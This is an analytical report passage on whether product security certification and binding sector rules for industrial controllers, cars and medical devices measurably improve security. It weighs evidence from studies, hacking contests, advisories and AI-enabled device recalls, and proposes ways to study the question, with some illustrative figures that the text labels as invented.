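Having the same team examine every product can reduce the bias. In *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) did this for 45 families of industrial products from ten vendors. They recorded each product's network traffic, worked out how its software handled commands, and looked for ways to get past its protections. A second person checked every finding.

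The researchers found at least one trivial vulnerability in every product family and reported 53 in all. Yet 74% of the products had at least one security certificate, mostly under schemes based on or similar to IEC 62443, the standards for industrial plants.

Many of the flaws were very basic. Of the devices that could be checked, 78% did not verify a cryptographic signature on new firmware, the device's built-in software. Only 51% had any login check for firmware updates, and in some of those it was just a built-in password. None of the systems required a signature on the control programs that plants load into them, and an assessor can spot a missing signature check without knowing anything about AI.

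The team picked products that were common among customers of Forescout, a security company that employed two of the three authors, including the lead author. Forescout sells equipment that monitors networks, so it benefits when plant owners worry about insecure controllers. The sample is a reasonable guide to what large organisations were running, but new products may be more secure.

Vendors also disputed some of the findings. Wetzels and colleagues came to agree with the vendor in fewer than five cases, but 10 to 15 issues remained in dispute, most of them with just two vendors.

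Other critics objected to counting design choices as vulnerabilities. An expert quoted in Tech Newsday's *Many OT products are ‘insecure by design,’ say researchers* (2022) pointed out that engineers never meant many industrial protocols to have login checks. Listing every such product could create thousands of CVEs without making plants any safer. Ron Fabela of the security firm SynSaber said in The Register's *Industrial systems' security got 99 problems and CVEs are one. Or more* (2022) that these weaknesses don't have patches in the usual sense.

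That is a fair objection to comparing products by their CVE counts, but an attacker can exploit a deliberate omission as easily as a mistake. A vendor can also lower its CVE count by denying that a weakness is a flaw. Yokogawa, for example, declined to assign a CVE to its unsigned firmware, and Emerson issued no advisories for five of the reported weaknesses because it didn't consider them vulnerabilities.

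If its findings are right, the study by Wetzels and colleagues shows that a buyer can't rely on a certificate to rule out even basic flaws. It doesn't show that certification is useless, because the uncertified quarter of the products had trivial flaws too, and the study doesn't compare the number of flaws in the two groups.

### Why evaluators miss flaws

Part of the problem is vague requirements. Wetzels and colleagues object that IEC 62443 separates its four levels of attacker using terms that are open to interpretation, such as "moderate resources". They imagine a teenager who enters hacking competitions and has free software and a few weeks. She could probably break into most products that use a vendor's own version of a common industrial protocol, but it's unclear whether she is a level 3 or a level 4 attacker.

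The levels also build on one another. A product at level 1, which covers careless users, may already meet an authentication requirement that counts towards level 4, which covers foreign states. Wetzels and colleagues doubt that assessors recheck that requirement more strictly when the maker applies for a higher level.

Many laboratories test only whether a security feature is present. Suppose an engineer's laptop asks for a password before it sends commands to a controller. The tester sees the password screen and records that the product has authentication. But if only the laptop checks the password, an attacker can send commands to the controller from another computer. Discovering this may take weeks of work on the vendor's unpublished protocol.

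Makers can also narrow the scope of an evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluators assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, the obvious way to attack such a camera.

*Understanding ISA/IEC 62443 Certification Pathways*, from ISASecure, which runs one of the main certification programmes for industrial products, confirms that scope varies between schemes. Panellists at ISASecure's May 2026 webinar said that a rival scheme lets customers exclude some requirements, while ISASecure evaluates all those that apply at the chosen level. ISASecure stands to benefit from that comparison. Its own certificates are also among those that Wetzels and colleagues counted, so covering every requirement may not be enough to prevent vulnerabilities.

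Even the vulnerability search in a Common Criteria evaluation is more limited than buyers might expect. Patel explains that in the evaluations now used in the United States, the laboratory searches public sources for known flaws and then tries attacks based on them. It assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. If the maker doesn't disclose that the product contains an old software library, the laboratory may not know to search for its flaws.

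The laboratory also tests most requirements one at a time, so it can miss flaws that appear only when two features interact. The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, which therefore has a reason not to be too strict. Patel draws on public documents and on work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and doesn't estimate how often each problem occurs.

AI components would make products harder to evaluate. A laboratory can check each of a firewall's encryption methods, but it can't list everything a trained model might do. Patel thinks it is unclear what to require of an image classifier, or how a laboratory would test for it. Searching public vulnerability catalogues wouldn't help much either, because they rarely cover trained weights. Evaluators who miss unsigned firmware are unlikely to be better at finding poisoned training data.

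### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

The most encouraging figures come from Cyber Essentials, a generic UK government scheme that certifies organisations rather than products. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

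*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an NCSC article by Anne W, reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. It has risen quickly. NCSC (2022) put it at 60% for small and medium-sized firms, and a year later the centre reported 80% fewer claims. The sources for the 60% and 92% figures don't give the number of claims, so the rise could reflect better security, a different mix of customers or a small number of claims.

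*Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants wrote for the science department (DSIT), compares 606 current or former certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. The consultants call it extremely difficult to establish complete causality, and suggest that organisations in the scheme may have been more inclined towards good security before they joined. They decided against measuring the effect on successful attacks, because attacks may be rare and victims may not report them. Their conclusions are more cautious than those of the minister for cyber security, who said in a speech published the same day, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

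Certified organisations are unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations are certified. About 31% of large businesses are certified, compared with 0.2% of businesses with fewer than ten staff.

Self-selection could make certified firms look much safer even if certification had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful firms make 20 claims a year per 10,000 firms and careless ones make 200, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of uncertified ones are, certified firms make 38 claims per 10,000 and uncertified firms make 182, a difference of 79%. The 80% figure compares organisations with the same insurance policy, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't rule out self-selection.

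Self-selection is weaker when organisations have no choice. About 35% of the scheme's users said they first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* also quotes St James's Place, a wealth management company that requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partners and reports around 80% fewer security incidents. This is weak evidence because it is one company's own figure, published by the organisation that runs the scheme, but a network-wide requirement leaves less room for careful firms to select themselves.

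DSIT cites a 2015 study in which the five controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities that researchers examined. The scheme therefore probably reduces successful attacks, though by less than 92%.

The advantage of Cyber Essentials may be that its five controls are so specific. The evaluation surveyed 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. A firm can evidently pass an audit of how it manages security and still lack basic protections, and the same could be true of an AI company certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The five controls are the same for a hospital as for a building firm, so any benefit they bring doesn't depend on knowledge of a particular industry.

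## Have sector rules made cars and medical devices more secure?

Binding rules are a better test of assurance than voluntary schemes like Cyber Essentials, because careless makers have to follow them too. Two binding security rules, UN Regulation 155 for cars and Section 524B for medical devices in the United States, have applied for long enough to look for results. There is little evidence on either, and much of it measures something other than security. The table lists the evidence from the weakest sign of better security to the strongest.

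| What the evidence measures | Regulation 155 | Section 524B |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Makers need certificates and approvals | FDA reviewers ask many more security questions |
| Design changes | Porsche and Audi stopped selling five models in Europe | No clear figures |
| Flaws found | Contest results, but no comparison of approved cars with earlier ones | Public warnings levelled off from 2022 to 2024 |
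| Speed of repair | No clear figures | Some figures on whether a patch exists, but not on how fast it came |
| Attacks | No clear figures | No known attacks on the devices in FDA alerts, so no starting point |

### Cars that left the market

The most visible effect of Regulation 155 came in 2024, when Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and the 718 Boxster and Cayman in Europe. Porsche said complying would be too costly and slow because it would have to redevelop the cars' electrical architecture (DispatchLIVE, 2024). The press linked nine models to the rule. S&P Global Mobility, a market research company, checked with its production forecasters and confirmed five: the three Porsches and Audi's R8 and TT.

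Porsche stopped selling the cars, which is good evidence that the rule affects products as well as paperwork. If the authorities had wanted only documents, Porsche could have written them and continued sales.

The models' age probably mattered too. The Macan dated from 2014 and the 718 from 2016, and Porsche already planned electric successors. S&P Global Mobility estimates that upgrading even a small, simple car can easily cost more than $1 million, and thinks it makes sense to withdraw models that sell in small numbers or are near the end of their life. For a model that sells 20,000 cars a year, $1 million is only $50 per car. Either upgrading the Porsches would have cost far more than that, or they had too little time left to justify it.

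None of these reports includes a security test of the withdrawn cars or their replacements. A new electric car may have better protection than a 2014 Macan but also more software and wireless connections to attack. The withdrawals did not make the cars already sold more secure. The Drive notes that two versions of the 718 could stay on sale because Porsche made so few of them.

### Hacking contests

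Pwn2Own Automotive is an annual contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into car-related products through previously unknown flaws. The figures come from the Zero Day Initiative (2025), which organises the contest, and from *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026).

| Contest | New flaws | Prize money | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 | $18,100 |
| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 | $13,800 |

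The number of flaws found rose by 55% in a year, possibly because more people were looking for them. The 2026 contest had a record 73 entries, according to Briefly's *Automotive systems get pwned at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026). The rise therefore doesn't show that cars became less secure. The lower average prize could mean that flaws had become easier to find, or that more teams chose targets with smaller prizes.

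The contests also mostly test the wrong products. On the last day in 2026, every successful attack was on a charger or on an entertainment unit from Alpine, Kenwood or Sony. Regulation 155 covers types of vehicle, so chargers can be sold without approval under it. Other targets that year included Tesla's infotainment system, but both contests in the table took place after July 2024, when the rule already applied to all new cars, so neither gives a "before" figure. The first contest, in January 2024, wouldn't give a good one either, because the products and the number of entries change from year to year.

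How often teams find the same flaw is a better guide to how many flaws exist than the total, which depends heavily on how many people look. On that last day, seven of the 13 successful entries used at least one flaw that somebody had already found. Suppose two teams each find ten flaws in the same product. If five are the same, the second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, and the product has about 20. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. Such estimates tend to be too low, because both teams find the easy flaws first.

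Neither the withdrawals nor the contests compare approved cars with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues attacked the sign recognition in four production cars but did not study the effect of approval.

### What the FDA asks makers to fix

When an application for a medical device is missing something, the FDA sends the maker a letter listing the deficiencies. Letters that raise cybersecurity list 15 security deficiencies on average, according to *One Year Later* (Schwartz, 2024). Schwartz's employer, the device security company Medcrypt, saw a 700% increase in letters with security deficiencies among its clients after October 2023, when the new requirements took full effect. However, Medcrypt doesn't give the number of letters, and it sells help with answering them. The FDA publishes no statistics to check the increase against.

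The share of 510(k) applications that receive any request for more information rose much less, from 63–68% to about 70%. Reviewers therefore seem to have added security questions mainly to letters they would have sent anyway.

Many of these questions are about documents. Blue Goat Cyber's *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026), a review of more than 30 letters from the company's own cases, found problems with the software bill of materials in 90% of them. The list was usually included but lacked details such as each component's end-of-support date. An industry speaker quoted by RAPS (2025) said reviewers follow a template and will raise a deficiency if they can't clearly see all four diagrams they expect.

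In some letters, FDA reviewers ask for more than documents. They have rejected automated scans that companies offered in place of penetration tests, in which people try to break into the device. If the maker then hires testers, learns that a password check is missing and adds one, the letter has made the device more secure. Nobody outside the companies and the FDA can tell how often this happens.

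### Why more disclosures can be good news

The US government publishes advisories about flaws in medical devices. In *Is FDA doing enough to support medical device security?*, Davis counts 12 advisories, covering six makers, between 2013 and late December 2016, when the FDA issued guidance on security after sale. In the next 19 months there were 35, covering 18 makers. The rate rose from about one every four months to almost two a month. The article's own monthly averages are higher and don't match its counts.

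Devices are very unlikely to have become seven times less secure in so short a time. The number of makers with advisories tripled, which suggests that many companies had started to look for flaws or admit to them. A maker with no advisories in 2015 probably had flaws but no procedure for publishing them. Outside researchers matter too. Medcrypt's *What the Medical Device Industry Can Learn From Past Cybersecurity Vulnerability Disclosures* (2025) reports that 68% of advisories mention them.

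The rate then levelled off from 2022 through 2024, according to Medcrypt, so it didn't change much when Section 524B took effect in March 2023. However, Medtech Insight's *Vulnerabilities Up 59%* describes a survey of 966 healthcare products that found 59% more vulnerabilities in 2023 than in 2022.

Security could have improved even if the rate stayed level. Section 524B requires makers to have a plan for disclosing flaws, so a successful law might reduce the number of flaws but increase the share that becomes public.

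Timing is a bigger problem, because hospitals keep devices for years, so most of the flaws disclosed in 2023 and 2024 were probably in devices that the law had never covered. Medcrypt's *The 2025 Medical Cybersecurity Landscape* (2026) found that 70% of the vulnerabilities in 2025 were basic ones such as built-in passwords, up from about 55% in earlier years. The company attributes the rise to regulatory pressure, which it says made manufacturers disclose old problems they already knew about. That is plausible, but there were only 23 advisories in 2025, and 11 concerned imaging software, so a few researchers interested in imaging could have changed the mix of vulnerabilities.

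Vulnerability counts also depend on who publishes them. Forescout reports that the US agency CISA issued advisories for 58% of published industrial vulnerabilities in 2024 and 22% in 2025. Someone who counted only CISA's advisories could mistake this change in publishing for a change in security.

### Are makers repairing flaws faster?

Of the possible security outcomes, Section 524B most directly addresses faster repair, since it requires makers to release fixes. The available figures are discouraging but weak. Medcrypt found that references to patches in advisories fell by 22% in 2024, the first full year of enforcement. It also reports that makers have issued patches 46.5% more often since the 2016 guidance, with no link between a flaw's severity and whether it gets a patch. Neither figure measures how long repairs took.

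Public records are rarely enough to tell whether sector rules have made cars and medical devices more secure. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) examined 3,756 flaws with dated evidence of exploitation, across all kinds of software. Only 590 also had a patch date, and none had a date for when the maker first heard of the flaw.

Repair times can also seem to improve when they haven't, because an average of completed repairs leaves out flaws that are still open. Suppose half of all flaws take six months to repair and half take three years, and this never changes. At the end of 2026, the average for flaws reported in 2020 will be 21 months. Of the flaws reported in early 2025, only the quick ones will have been repaired, so the average will be six months. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) warns of this problem in its own data, where repair times seem to improve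 for flaws from 2022 onwards. Researchers can correct for it by including the unrepaired flaws and estimating what share remains open after each month.

Repairs have also improved where no device or car regulator was involved. *X.js* (2026) studied software packages for Node.js, a system that runs many web services, and found that the share of advisories without a recorded patch fell from 70% in the years up to 2018 to 6% in 2026. If medical devices showed the same improvement, Section 524B might not have contributed to it.

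After a manufacturer writes a patch, someone still has to install it on the device. For *Patching Up* (2025), Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three device makers. They found that updates were laborious and costly for both sides. They doubt that healthcare can adopt ordinary security patching without being overwhelmed. A law that makes manufacturers write patches faster may therefore do little for patients unless hospitals get more help installing them.

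### Too few attacks to count

A fall in successful attacks would be the best evidence that sector rules have improved security, but there may have been no successful attacks to begin with. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) lists 18 FDA safety communications about device security between June 2013 and January 2025. For each one, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, the agency knew of no injured patient and no deliberate attack on a device in clinical use.

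Of the 18 FDA alerts in the list, 15 came between 2017 and 2022 and only one came after Section 524B took effect. Menon describes a notable increase over time, but the dates don't support that for recent years. The law can hardly explain the drop, because so many devices in use were older than the law. The number of alerts also depends on which flaws the FDA decides deserve one.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

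None of these figures separates AI components from other software. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes the public information on machine-learning devices as dispersed and unstructured, so nobody can simply look up how many known flaws these devices have.

Recalls are easier to study. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, and 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients or their data.

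Validation may explain only part of the difference in recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. Alternatively, they may sell more devices, so more users notice errors.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or August 2024 and found a weaker link.

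| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference in recall rates between devices with and without a clinical study is threefold, but it shrank once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are very uncertain. Devices with missing information about a study had 1.39 times the recall rate, with a plausible range from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true difference could be zero. Hardware was associated with a larger difference, as products that combined it with software had 4.45 times the recall rate of standalone software.

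Together the two studies give some reason to think that testing a model on patients before sale prevents errors. They provide no evidence about attacks, because recalls don't measure security. Lee and colleagues sorted recalls into five causes, none of which was security. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 42 root causes, which has no heading for security either. The most common cause in its 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices was "software design", which could include a missing password check or a harmless display error.

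Some recalls result from security flaws. In June 2019, for example, Medtronic recalled 11 models of insulin pump because no update could stop an attacker from changing their settings. But a vulnerable device that nobody has examined won't appear in recall data, and a maker that looks for flaws and recalls its products promptly will seem worse than one that doesn't.

Neither these studies nor the laboratory tests of attacks on cars, robots and medical images compare how well AI components resist attack with and without assurance.

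### A study that could answer the question

Regulation 155 created a natural experiment because it applied to new types of car from July 2022 but to older types only from July 2024. S&P Global Mobility points out that makers couldn't drop all their older models, so they had to pay to make the popular ones comply. Those popular models should therefore exist in versions with and without the changes made to comply.

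Researchers could buy cars from just before and just after each upgrade. For comparison, they could buy newer models built on the same dates that had complied from the start. The same testers would spend 200 hours on each car without knowing which group it belonged to. These results are invented:

| Average number of usable flaws found | Built early 2024 | Built late 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
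| Older models, upgraded to comply | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Newer models that already complied | 8 | 6 | −2 |

The number of flaws per car fell by two in the newer models without any new legal requirement, perhaps because suppliers' software got better. Subtracting that improvement leaves an estimated three fewer flaws per car due to the rule. This estimate is right only if both groups would have improved equally without the rule.

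For a fair comparison, researchers would need to test the earlier cars with their original factory software, because updates may already have fixed their flaws. They would also need the actual upgrade dates, since makers may have upgraded some models well before the deadline. Withdrawn models need separate treatment, because removing the least secure cars from sale raises average security even if no car is repaired. Researchers can still test the withdrawn Porsches, which stayed on sale in Britain, according to Magzter's *UK KEEPS PORSCHES AS EU CYBER RULES COME IN*.

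For the AI component, the testers would add altered signs, projected lane markings and a tampered model file, and record how often each attack changes what the car does. If the upgrade changed only the car's network and not the camera model, the altered signs would work equally well on both versions. The study would then show that the rule hadn't affected the model, but not whether assuring a model against attack works.

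The FDA's draft guidance on AI could provide a better test of whether sector rules improve security, because it names attacks on models. Researchers could measure how easily they can fool current devices before the guidance becomes final, then repeat the measurements on devices submitted afterwards.

A similar study of Section 524B could compare devices submitted in the year before March 2023 with those submitted in the year after October 2023, leaving out the months when the FDA gave makers time to adjust. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* describes low-risk devices that need no substantive review before sale, and these could serve as the comparison group. They are simpler, though, and may have improved at a different rate. Some makers may also have rushed to submit weak applications before the deadline, which would make the law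 look more effective than it was.

Either study would be expensive but feasible. Suppose the average device has ten usable flaws, with a standard deviation of six, and the law cuts the average to seven. Researchers would need about 63 devices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Attacks are much harder to study. If attackers successfully hit one device in 1,000 each year and the law halved that rate, researchers would have to follow about 47,000 devices in each group for a year to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

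To measure how quickly device makers fix security flaws, researchers need better records more than they need data on more devices. *FDA could intensify focus on medtech cybersecurity in 2026* (Law, 2025) quotes an insurance broker's forecast that the FDA would start auditing how well makers' security processes work after devices are sold. If such audits record when a maker learned of each flaw and when it released the fix, they could supply the dates that public databases lack.

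### A call to test the assessments

Some people in the security industry also want this kind of research. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for studies of whether security assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations that score well suffer fewer incidents. It also calls for research on whether poor assessments create a false sense of security.

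Three of the paper's authors, including two co-founders, work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers. They disclose that Irregular could profit if others adopt the paper's recommendations, and independent reviewers at the research organisation RAND looked for signs of bias. This financial interest is a good reason to be cautious about the paper's proposals for more auditing. It matters less for this proposal, because Irregular's business would suffer if high scores were found not to predict fewer incidents.

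The paper is mainly about companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and there are too few of them to compare incidents reliably. Even if 10% of low-scoring organisations and only 5% of high-scoring ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would need about 430 organisations in each group to detect the difference. There are enough medical device makers for such a comparison, provided they report their incidents.
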